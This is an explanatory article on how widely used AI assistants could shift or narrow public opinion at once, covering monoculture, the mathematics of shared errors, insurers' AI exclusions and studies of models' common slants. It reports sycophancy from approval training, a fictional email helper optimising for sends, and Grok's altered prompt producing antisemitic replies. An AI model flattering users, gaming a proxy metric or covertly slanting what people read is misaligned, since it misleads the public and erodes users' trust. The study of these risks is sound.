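# How AI could shift public opinion across the world at once, and why such shifts are hard to detect in advance

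## What a correlated effect on public opinion is

A correlated effect on public opinion is a change in many people's beliefs or behaviour that has one shared cause and therefore moves them in the same direction at about the same time. The worry is that a slant or flaw in a widely used AI assistant could cause such a change, and that the change could become large before anyone noticed it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. People use these assistants to look things up, draft messages and get advice. A handful of companies make the most popular ones, so millions of people may consult the same model on the same day.

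### Two invented cases

In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) illustrate the worry with a story called the Cynical Email Helper. A technology company with over a billion users adds a feature that reads a user's email and drafts full replies. Many users cannot tell why the helper proposes a given reply, so the company adds an explanation that only the user sees. For example, when Julia invites a user to a party at eight, the helper drafts a reply that accepts but asks to come at nine. The explanation says that the user is meeting Kevin until 8:30, and that the reply leaves this out because Julia might be jealous or offended.

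The company has programmed the helper to improve from feedback, which is positive whenever a user sends the suggested message. Nervous users send more of the suggestions, so the explanations gradually focus more on how the other person might take offence. Users feel supported in tricky situations that the explanations have partly created. A large part of the population becomes anxious about writing to others and quick to take offence. It takes years for people to notice. The company measured how much people used the helper but never asked them how they felt about their email.

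The companion story, the Indulging Advice Bot, is about a chatbot that helps people talk through the stresses of their lives. It passes a six-month test in which users report a large benefit and almost never regret using it. Its makers then release a free version that runs offline, and more than half of all people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. One person acting alone would have only briefly considered dropping out of college or quitting a job. But the bot gives the same advice to several people in the same group of friends, each finds the others considering the same step, and whole groups leave their jobs or courses together. The test could not have shown this because it had not recruited whole groups of friends.

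Critch and Russell wrote both stories as fiction, so neither is evidence that any assistant has done this. The stories are useful because they show exactly what went wrong. The email company tracked the wrong quantity, while the makers of the advice bot tracked a sensible one, but in people who did not yet influence each other.

A shorter example in the same paper involves no bad advice. A person whom a bot persuades to spend a lunch break in Central Park has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people to go at once, the park is terribly crowded. Critch and Russell conclude that an AI system should act differently, and usually more cautiously, depending on how many copies of it are running.

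### Definitions

Local harm affects only some people or places, so the people it doesn't reach can help or serve as a comparison. If one clinic's chatbot misinforms its patients, patients at other clinics do better, and the difference may expose the fault. A correlated effect weakens both protections because the people who might have noticed or helped have changed too. Errors that everyone shares also do not average out as independent errors do.

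Systemic risk is the risk of damage to a whole system, such as a society's public debate, rather than to separate parts of it. In finance the term usually refers to the collapse of a financial system through linked failures. Writers on AI use it more broadly, as does *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents that takes its definition from the EU's AI Act. The reviewers found that the literature mostly describes risks that build up gradually, like climate change. The 50 sources of risk they collected include reliance on a few dominant models, centralised platforms, and the difficulty of noticing subtle or slow harm. Critch and Russell compare such harm to lead in food, which accumulates in the body even though no single meal contains enough for the eater to notice. The reviewers recorded what academics had written without judging how plausible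 it was, so their list should not be read as a forecast.

Correlated effects and systemic risk overlap but are not the same. If an assistant corrected a common medical misconception among hundreds of millions of people, the effect would be correlated but beneficial. AI can also damage a public institution without changing anyone's mind, for instance by generating more paperwork than its staff can process.

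A correlated effect can be a shift, which moves the average opinion, or a narrowing, which reduces the spread of opinions around the average. Suppose five people rate a policy 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Their average is 5, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread, is 2. If all five move up one point, the average becomes 6 and the standard deviation stays at 2, which is a pure shift. If instead each moves halfway towards 5, the ratings become 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.5. The standard deviation falls to 1 but the average is still 5, so a poll that reported only averages would show no change.

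Writing on this subject sometimes confuses a narrowing in what models write with a narrowing in what people think. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) deals mainly with what models write. In one of its examples, a model sometimes contorts a sentence to make a nurse a woman, even after an opening that refers to "his partner". The paper argues that each such narrowing looks small, but that together they gradually reduce people's influence over their own culture. Researchers can check how small each narrowing is in a model's output, but the loss of influence is a prediction about society.

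Correlated effects on public opinion become possible when people use one system, or several that make similar errors, where they previously relied on many independent judgements. This condition is usually called monoculture. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines people who let an AI system do part of the work of forming their beliefs. It argues that when large populations rely on similar systems with overlapping training data and objectives, their beliefs and their ways of justifying them can grow more alike.

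### Three causes

The most familiar cause is deliberate propaganda, in which someone uses AI to push public opinion in a direction they have chosen. Risk taxonomies tend to list it separately. For example, the taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues, reproduced in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), separates large-scale disinformation campaigns that aim to manipulate public opinion from systems that inadvertently spread false or misleading information.

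An unintended bias is a slant in a model's answers that nobody planned. It can come from the training text, the preferences of the people who rated its answers during training, or a careless line in its instructions. The bias pushes everyone who asks about the affected topic in roughly the same direction.

A side effect of training for user approval works differently, because the answers may vary from user to user. Developers commonly train models on judgements of which answers people prefer. Because people tend to like agreement, this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to confirm what the user already believes. The Cynical Email Helper is an example, with use of the "send" button as the measure of approval. A real but much milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable.

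A propaganda campaign has an author, so investigators can look for accounts, payments and orders. In the other two cases nobody gave an order, so the only evidence may be the pattern itself, in the answers or in the people who read them. These cases are harder to detect and are of most interest here. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to share part of that concern. According to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

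The boundary between accidental and deliberate bias is not clean, because an accidental bias becomes closer to a choice when a company discovers it and leaves it in place. Critch and Russell sort risks by whether the makers of a system expected a large impact, expected harm, or intended harm, and they place "willful indifference" between honest error and intent. In their example of willful indifference, some employees suspect that a profitable product is making its users create problems for each other, but an outside audit cannot prove it and the company carries on.

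### How one model reaches every user

A language model is a very large file of numbers set by training. The provider runs identical copies of this file in its data centres and sends each conversation to one of them, so any bias left by training is present in every conversation. The provider also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation in a product. Adding a sentence to that prompt, such as one asking the model to be more encouraging, can affect users around the world on the same day. An update replaces the file itself. Providers often release updates in stages, but most users usually end up on the new version. Central control also lets providers fix problems quickly, as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update showed. The advice bot in Critch and Russell's story would be harder to fix because its users had downloaded it, and no later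 correction would reach a copy running offline.

### How many people this concerns

By early December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI figures reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the company's earlier weekly figures of 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025.

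Most people in the world still do not use such tools, though estimates of how many vary by about a billion. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* estimates that roughly one person in six used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. In a world population of 8.28 billion, that would leave about 6.9 billion non-users. Microsoft scales up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to each country's working-age population, and coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Kemp (2026), in *Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report*, counts 2.42 billion active users in April 2026, which would leave about 5.9 billion non-users, or seven people in ten. He adds that the count may not represent unique individuals. EMARKETER's *Worldwide GenAI Adoption Forecast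 2026* (2026) gives a similar total of 2.39 billion monthly users. Microsoft's share is probably too low for late 2026, since ChatGPT alone now reportedly has 1.2 billion weekly users.

"Non-user" is a loose term, however. Kemp also estimates that 4.02 billion adults use some form of AI in a given month, counting features in office and design software, and notes that AI summaries now appear at the top of Google's search results. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may therefore read AI-generated text every day. People can also adopt opinions from friends whose views a chatbot has changed.

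Exposure also varies among users. In the survey that Kemp relies on, which covered more than 240,000 people in 54 large economies in late 2025, 89.4 percent of internet users aged 16 to 24 had used some form of AI in the past month, compared with fewer than half of those aged 65 and over. The share was 97.5 percent in Kenya and 62.8 percent in the United Kingdom. Among AI users, 58.8 percent said they used it to find information and 37.8 percent to get advice on problems, which is closer to what the advice bot did. People also use different products. EMARKETER estimates that 545.6 million of the users it counts are in China, which has its own model makers, and OpenAI reserves some ChatGPT features for its roughly 100 million paying customers.

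"Uniform deployment", the idea that everybody talks to one system, is therefore an approximation. It is most accurate for people who use the same product on the same plan in the same period, and much less accurate for humanity as a whole. A shift that began in AI use would probably appear first among younger people who are online.

### Where the idea sits among other risks

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, includes these concerns in a list of seven threats to a society's ability to form shared judgements and act on them. It also sorts the threats by how they relate to alignment, the methods developers use to make models helpful and safe.

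| Threat | How it would work | Relation to alignment methods |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on similarly tuned models, and the range of ideas in public debate narrows | The methods cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants agree with their users, whose views harden | The methods cause it |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read | Independent of them |
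| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to make than to check | Independent of them |
| Unauditable authority | Opaque systems take more decisions than overseers can review | Remaining flaws in models make it worse |
| Normative centralisation | Governments buy AI with the developer's values built in | The methods cause it |
| Power concentration | AI replaces human work and participation, and citizens lose leverage | Independent of them |

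Homogenisation and reinforcement are the two threats that act directly on opinion, and the draft rightly treats them separately. Homogenisation is a narrowing of the arguments and ways of framing problems that people meet in public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say they are not claiming that AI will convert populations to a single ideology. They grant that some standardisation is useful, since people need to understand each other. They also accept the objection that the market will reward models with more varied ideas in the case of scientific research, where sameness is a drawback. They doubt that it holds for official communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where users often prefer a safe and consistent answer. The studies they cite here measure the variety of model output or, in one writing experiment, the stated views of individual users, rather than changes in public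 debate.

Reinforcement can instead drive opinions apart. Two people with opposite views may each find an assistant that agrees with them, and their positions may diverge while their prose grows more alike. Whether this counts as a correlated effect depends on what one measures. Both people become more certain and more resistant to correction, even though their positions don't move in the same direction, and the same training for approval is the cause in both cases. A survey that recorded only which side people were on could miss this effect completely.

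According to the draft, reinforcement can become a problem for society only if long-term memory and personalisation are widely used, assistants replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, and providers gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that the same technology could reduce polarisation, because a system personalised to a user's values could present an opposing argument in terms the user finds persuasive. But they expect commercial incentives to favour agreement unless developers deliberately design against it.

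## Why shared errors do not cancel out, and how this differs from local harm

When many people estimate the same quantity, some guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes partly cancel in the average. They cancel only to the extent that they are independent. Any part of the mistake that everyone shares because it comes from the same source stays in the average, no matter how many people there are.

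### The error of an average

Suppose that n people each estimate what percentage of the national budget goes to foreign aid. Each person's error is their estimate minus the true figure. For an opinion with no correct answer, the error can be the difference between what the person thinks and what they would have thought without the source. Assume that each error has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and that the errors of any two people have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

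The variance is the square of the standard deviation. To get the variance of the average error, add the n individual variances, each σ², and the n(n − 1) covariances between different people, each ρσ². Then divide by n². The result simplifies to

Variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows. The first does not depend on n at all.

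With a million people and a σ of 10 percentage points, the average typically differs from the truth by 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 point, if ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.01, it typically differs by √[100 × (0.01 + 0.99/1,000,000)], or about 1 point. An average of only about 100 independent people would be just as accurate. Adding a second million people would barely reduce the error.

| Correlation ρ | Typical error of the average, in points | Independent people who would do as well |
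|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | about 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 1 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | about 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

A correlation as small as 0.01 arises if everyone's estimate contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 point and a personal error with a standard deviation of about 9.95 points. Two neighbours who compared their estimates would see almost only their personal errors. A slant in an AI assistant can therefore be too small to notice in any one user and still account for nearly all the error in the average.

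The shared error also matters when it reaches only some people. If half of the million use the assistant, the average is off by about half a point, which is still 50 times the figure for independent errors. The formula covers errors that could fall on either side. If the assistant always leans the same way, it also shifts the average by a constant amount, which doesn't cancel out either.

### Equal expected harm, unequal risk

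A shared cause can make the risk very different without changing the expected amount of harm. Suppose 1,000 communities each have a 1 percent chance of suffering some harm in a given year. If the chances are independent, about 10 communities suffer it each year, usually between 4 and 16, and the probability that none does is about 1 in 23,000. If a single cause determines the outcome for all of them, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 99 percent chance that none is harmed and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are harmed at once.

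Past experience is also much less informative in the second case. One year of records gives a fair idea of the danger when harms are independent, but when they share a cause, there is a 90 percent chance of ten years in a row without harm. Those years would look the same as ten years with no danger.

A thousand simultaneous harms can be more than a thousand times as bad as one, so the two cases can differ even if their long-run totals are the same. If voters in ten towns believe a false election date, officials can repeat the vote there, but if voters everywhere believe it, the country has no valid election. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms as one of four marks of systemic risk. The others are the scale of the damage, its possible irreversibility, and connections so complex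 that nobody can fully predict how the damage will spread.

In finance, the term describes failures that spread from one bank to another, but each person can get a shared error directly from the source. Hacker and colleagues distinguish failures of one widely used model from simultaneous failures of several models built on similar data or designs. Both raise ρ in the formula. Competition between assistants therefore protects the public only to the extent that their errors differ, and researchers can measure that difference.

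### What local harm leaves in place

In the independent version of the example, about 990 communities are unharmed each year, or 99 for each community in trouble. When the shared cause strikes, no unharmed communities are left to help. Outside help matters for beliefs as well as for floods or fires. People usually correct a mistaken belief because someone who doesn't hold it, such as a teacher, colleague or journalist, tells them something they hadn't considered.

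A second opinion helps less when both sources tend to make the same mistakes. If each source gets a question wrong with probability q, then t independent sources all get it wrong with probability q^t. Three independent sources that each err one time in ten will all be wrong one time in a thousand. If the three rely on the same model and make the same mistakes, they will all be wrong one time in ten. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how applying to several lenders or employers that share a model is much like applying to one.

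Cohen and colleagues also ask when it helps to repeat a training procedure on the same data. Some errors come from chance events within the procedure, so a fresh run may avoid them. Others come from a gap in the data. If the data include nobody from some small group of qualified applicants, every model trained on that data may reject the group. They prove that in the worst case only more data will remove such failures. Their theorems are about yes-or-no classification, so they apply to conversations only by analogy. Still, if two assistants have the same gap in their training data, they may give the same wrong answer, and a user who checks one against the other may take the agreement as confirmation.

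A shared error reduces the number of people who are likely to object, including among those who would have to take a correction seriously. It rarely removes every critic, because most people still do not use AI assistants. A single specialist with the right evidence can also publish a correction that reaches everyone.

### Insurance against losses that arrive together

Insurance depends on pooling losses that are mostly independent. Suppose each harmed community in the example loses $1 million. Expected claims are $10 million a year in both versions. If the harms are independent, an insurer with $20 million can pay every claim in more than 99 percent of years. If they have one cause, the insurer usually pays nothing, but in a bad year it owes $1 billion, so it would need 50 times the reserves to sell the same policies.

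Insurers have begun to worry about AI for this reason. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* links the requests to fears of systemic, correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. They cannot price the risk that a fault in a widely used model leads to thousands of claims at once, which Kalinich called "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

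In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which can include defamation, the insured harm closest to a shift in what people believe. AI Central gives the example of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company seeking more than $110 million from Google. According to its complaint, Google's AI Overview feature invented a lawsuit by the state's attorney general against the company, and customers who read about it cancelled contracts. If the complaint is right, one false answer misled many people in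 the same direction, although only one company bore the loss.

It is unclear how much cover companies have lost. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. AIG and Chubb are now among the insurers that could use the Verisk wording, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Jergler reports that more insurers are filing to use it, but that how widely it is used may not be known until policies come up for renewal. Such exclusions were still not widespread in policies against cyberattacks in December 2026, according to the law firm Stewarts in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026).

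Insurance brokers, who negotiate for the companies that buy cover, are resisting AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage arm, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on it. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and that the industry needed to understand how the risks add up (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A few insurers sell cover for AI errors, but with low limits; Munich Re's goes up to $50 million. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

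The insurers' behaviour is reasonable evidence that they expect losses from shared models to be correlated. It is weaker evidence of how likely those losses are, because there have been few claims and insurers also have ordinary reasons to avoid a new technology whose legal position is unsettled. The evidence also concerns lawsuits and damaged property. Nobody sells insurance against the public being misled, so insurance never spread the losses from most harm of that kind.

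### Advice that is harmless only in small numbers

In the cases so far, the source has made an error. Advice can also be correct for each person who receives it and still do harm because too many people follow it. Critch and Russell's crowded park is a mild case. A more serious one would be an assistant that tells customers of a slightly shaky bank to move their savings. One customer who follows the advice is being prudent and has almost no effect on the bank. If a million follow it in the same week, the bank may fail, and customers who never asked the assistant may lose their savings.

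Critch and Russell use the term scope sensitivity for the ability to take the number of running copies into account. Each copy would need at least a rough idea of how many others there are. That takes some communication between copies, perhaps through human overseers who limit the size of a trial. A company that runs its model in its own data centres already knows how many copies are running, but the developers of a model that people download and run offline do not.

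Checking answers one at a time for accuracy would miss the problem, because the bank advice is accurate every time. A reviewer would have to ask what happens if everyone who asks the question acts on the answer. If several options are about equally good, an assistant can simply vary which one it recommends. When only one option is good, caution can itself be harmful, as it would be if an assistant withheld sound medical advice because millions might follow it. Critch and Russell describe the existing methods for limiting a system's impact as preliminary, and as of 2023 nobody had applied them to systems that work with natural language.

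### The monoculture argument

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the best-known formal argument against monoculture in 2021. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. The firms can see the candidates' true ranking only imperfectly. Each firm can use its own algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm available to both. They show that each firm can prefer the shared algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. When both use the shared algorithm, the second firm picks the next name on the same flawed list, whereas its own algorithm would have added new information.

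The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower even though each driver is right to take it. In the model, monoculture likewise arises from sensible individual choices, without anyone making a mistake or intending harm.

Raghavan has since criticized some of the conclusions that others draw from such arguments. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) begin with the comparison to farming, where planting a single crop variety puts the whole harvest at risk from one disease. They think a quick analogy like this should not convince anyone. They then examine the most prominent objection, that people whom a shared algorithm ranks low will be shut out everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If two firms share a ranking of three candidates, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the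 runner-up. One candidate is left without a job, just as when the firms use different rankings.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously, but give three reasons why it is weaker than it looks. First, human judgements are not independent either, since hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Second, firms can choose whether to use a shared tool, and a firm that finds good candidates whom the tool overlooks will profit. Third, they cite a result that, when firms have this choice, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach.

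Hedden and Raghavan's third reason is that a single system can combine the information of many. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates under three arrangements, in which all firms shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, each firm had its own estimate, or all firms shared the average of those separate estimates. The shared average always did best, with separate estimates close behind and the single noisy estimate some distance further back. That last arrangement, the ordinary monoculture, did worse because it had less information. They doubt that pooling is always practical, since someone would have to collect all the separate judgements first.

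### From hiring to belief

The reply about exclusion doesn't apply to belief, because there is no fixed number of places and a whole population can accept the same false claim. Hedden and Raghavan recognise the general point with the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They expect competition to limit this, since nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winner were always the same. Columnists and researchers face similar pressure because they gain from having something new to say. But someone who only wants to know whether a medicine is safe gains nothing from having a different answer from their neighbours.

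Their point about human judgement does apply here. People shared newspapers, schoolbooks and prejudices before chatbots, so the effect of AI assistants should be measured against the correlation that already existed, not against zero. If ρ was already 0.01 and assistants raise it to 0.04, the typical error of the average in the earlier example rises from 1 point to 2. If assistants replace a source that people shared even more widely, such as a single state broadcaster, ρ could fall.

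Market pressure is weaker for many beliefs than for hiring. A firm that relies on a bad ranking ends up with worse employees and has a reason to look for other information. A voter with a mistaken view of trade policy loses almost nothing by being wrong, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. Someone with a mistaken belief about their own health or money is in a position closer to the firm's.

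Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration, or trying options whose value is still uncertain, perhaps the most compelling. They model exploration as a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, where each person plays the machine with the better record so far. If the better machine has an unlucky start, people who all see the same record abandon it, and they get no new evidence to correct their mistake. If people belong to separate groups that see only their own records, one group may stay with the better machine long enough to learn that it is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than separate records to leave a society wrong about which machine is better.

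They regard this as a strong reason to prefer variety where anyone can choose any option regardless of what others do, which is true of beliefs but not of hiring. The model fits practical beliefs best, such as which remedy helps a bad back, because people who try a remedy see some result. It fits opinions about distant events less well, since holding one seldom produces evidence of whether it is true. A little randomness in the recommendations, or a minority of people who ignore them, can counter the problem by keeping enough exploration going.

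### When the shared source is accurate

Shared sources can also improve people's beliefs, much like the pooled estimates in the simulation. A source that draws on thousands of independent observations can be far more accurate than its readers would be alone, and everyone who consults it benefits at once. Weather forecasts work this way. Language models may also pool information, since they learn from the writing of a very large number of people. But they don't necessarily do it well, because that writing also contains popular mistakes and later training can favour some answers over others.

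A shared source can make each person more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. In the earlier example, a million people's estimates are typically off by 10 points, with a correlation of 0.01, so their average is off by about 1. If they all adopt the answer of an assistant that is typically off by 2 points, each person's typical error falls from 10 points to 2. But because they all make the same error, their average is now also off by 2 points instead of 1. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each person has good reason to switch, but the group as a whole does worse.

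A patient choosing a treatment should care about the first comparison, while the result of a referendum depends more on the second. If the assistant were typically off by less than 1 point, both would improve.

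## How similar the answers are across users and models

A shared error reaches more of the public when people get similar answers from AI. Two people may get similar answers because they use the same product, or because rival companies' models make the same mistakes. Personalisation and differences between companies can make the answers less alike, but this does not always protect public debate.

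### One company's decisions

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, show how quickly one company can change what people read. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) sampled 12,000 queries from collections of real searches and ran them in both 2024 and 2025, for a total of 24,000 across 243 countries. Because the queries stayed the same, changes in what people search for cannot explain the differences between the two years.

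Seven countries received AI Overviews in 2024, and 229 did in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42 to 67 percent. A few countries, including France, Turkey and China, still received none.

The change was largest for Covid. In 2024, in the seven countries that had the feature, Google answered about half of all health queries with AI but only 1 percent of Covid queries. By 2025 the Covid figure was over 66 percent. These figures suggest that Google deliberately limited AI answers about Covid in 2024 and later stopped. Aral and colleagues point out that companies rarely announce such decisions. AI answers about Covid also showed their sources only half the time, compared with 92 percent for other subjects.

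Aral and colleagues infer that the change is linked to an executive order President Trump signed in January 2025, which ended government efforts to limit Covid misinformation online. But they measured only once a year, so they cannot tell whether the change came days or months after the order. AI answers also became more common on every other subject in the same period.

Aral and colleagues compared the text of AI answers with that of traditional search results and found less variety in the AI answers for every category of query. People who see a list of links can open different ones, but a Pew analysis that Aral and colleagues cite found that users clicked on an ordinary result in only 8 percent of visits with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits without one.

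A change to a system prompt can take effect even faster. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the bot's instructions that had been active for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. The lines it identified included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

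Users noticed both faults quickly because the replies were so strange. A milder slant is harder to spot. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to add context to users' posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran Grok on human-written posts about abortion, following the version of the feature that X had made public. Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions. A user who read only one explanation could not have seen the pattern.

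### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. The events had already been decided, but the prompt did not reveal the outcome. Each model gave a probability, and Spiro defined its error as that probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 when he excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

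Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the variance of an average. Spiro concludes that they work as a single oracle with some noise. However, much of the correlation may come from the way he defined error.

Both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome, so both are zero or negative if the event happens and zero or positive if it does not. The errors are therefore correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two strangers answer every question with a random number between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 0.25, and each random number has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The covariance of the two errors is 0.25, because they share only the outcome, and the variance of each error is 0.25 + 0.083, or 0.333. Their correlation is therefore 0.25/0.333, or 0.75. By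 Spiro's measure, three people guessing at random would also count as only 1.2 independent forecasters.

The models did much better than random guessing, so it is fairer to compare them with forecasters of similar accuracy. Two equally accurate forecasters would make correlated errors even if their forecasts had nothing in common except their relation to the outcome. If both are well calibrated, meaning that the events they rate at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, and half of the events happen, the correlation equals their average squared error divided by 0.25. The models' average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, which gives a correlation between 0.64 and 0.73, or higher if fewer than half of the events happen. This benchmark is approximate because the models were not perfectly calibrated. The actual correlation of 0.77 is close to it, so it is only weak evidence that the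 models share flaws of their own.

Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, which is fair only if the human errors came from similar yes-or-no questions. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, because the outcome is the same within each group and so cannot produce a correlation. A clearer sign of a common flaw in Spiro's results is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so someone who switched from one model to another would still have received forecasts that were too high.

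Multiple-choice questions avoid the shared-outcome problem because there are several ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they agreed on roughly 60 percent of incorrect answers, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). Two models that each picked at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and people as well as models pick them more often, so not all of the extra agreement comes from the way companies build models. Ross and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that agreement on errors increases as models become more capable.

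Models also give similar answers to questions that have no wrong answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

### Whether they lean the same way

It matters more if models from different companies push contested opinions in the same direction than if they all describe time as a river. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether they do, using nine models from five families, including GPT, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They collected human-written posts and arguments on 13 topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models either to improve a post or to turn an argument into a post, and in both cases to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

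Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the model edited it. The main analysis included only posts that still took the writer's side after editing, since a writer would be unlikely to publish one that had switched sides. Including the others gave similar results.

The different model families tended to move the posts in the same directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. If the editing had been neutral, the changes would have averaged out to about zero on each topic, but one version of Gemma moved the posts by a statistically significant amount on every topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest the models are alike because companies train them on much of the same internet text.

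The correlation between the models' edits and the opinions they express when asked directly was only 0.41. The models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts to be less favourable to it. An auditor who only asked a model for its opinion could therefore get the direction of its edits wrong.

Eight of the nine models were open-weight (anyone can download them), so the experiment provides less evidence about the most widely used assistants. The scores also depend on how closely a text resembles typical posts for or against, so they could change because of style rather than opinion. To check this, Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the scores moved in the expected directions. The experiment is good evidence that rival models can slant text in similar ways. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a separate mathematical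 model to examine whether readers' opinions follow.

Most tests of political lean also find that models lean the same way. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four methods and found left-leaning preferences in most of the conversational systems it examined. In a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, people judged answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and rated every model as leaning at least slightly left (Fox Business, *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this lean (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

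But some models lean much more than others. People in the Hoover study rated OpenAI's o3 as leaning towards the Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics, but rated a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that way on only six. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a similar gap in a 2026 test by the Washington Post. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of cases, and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent, which suggests that a company can avoid much of the lean if it tries.

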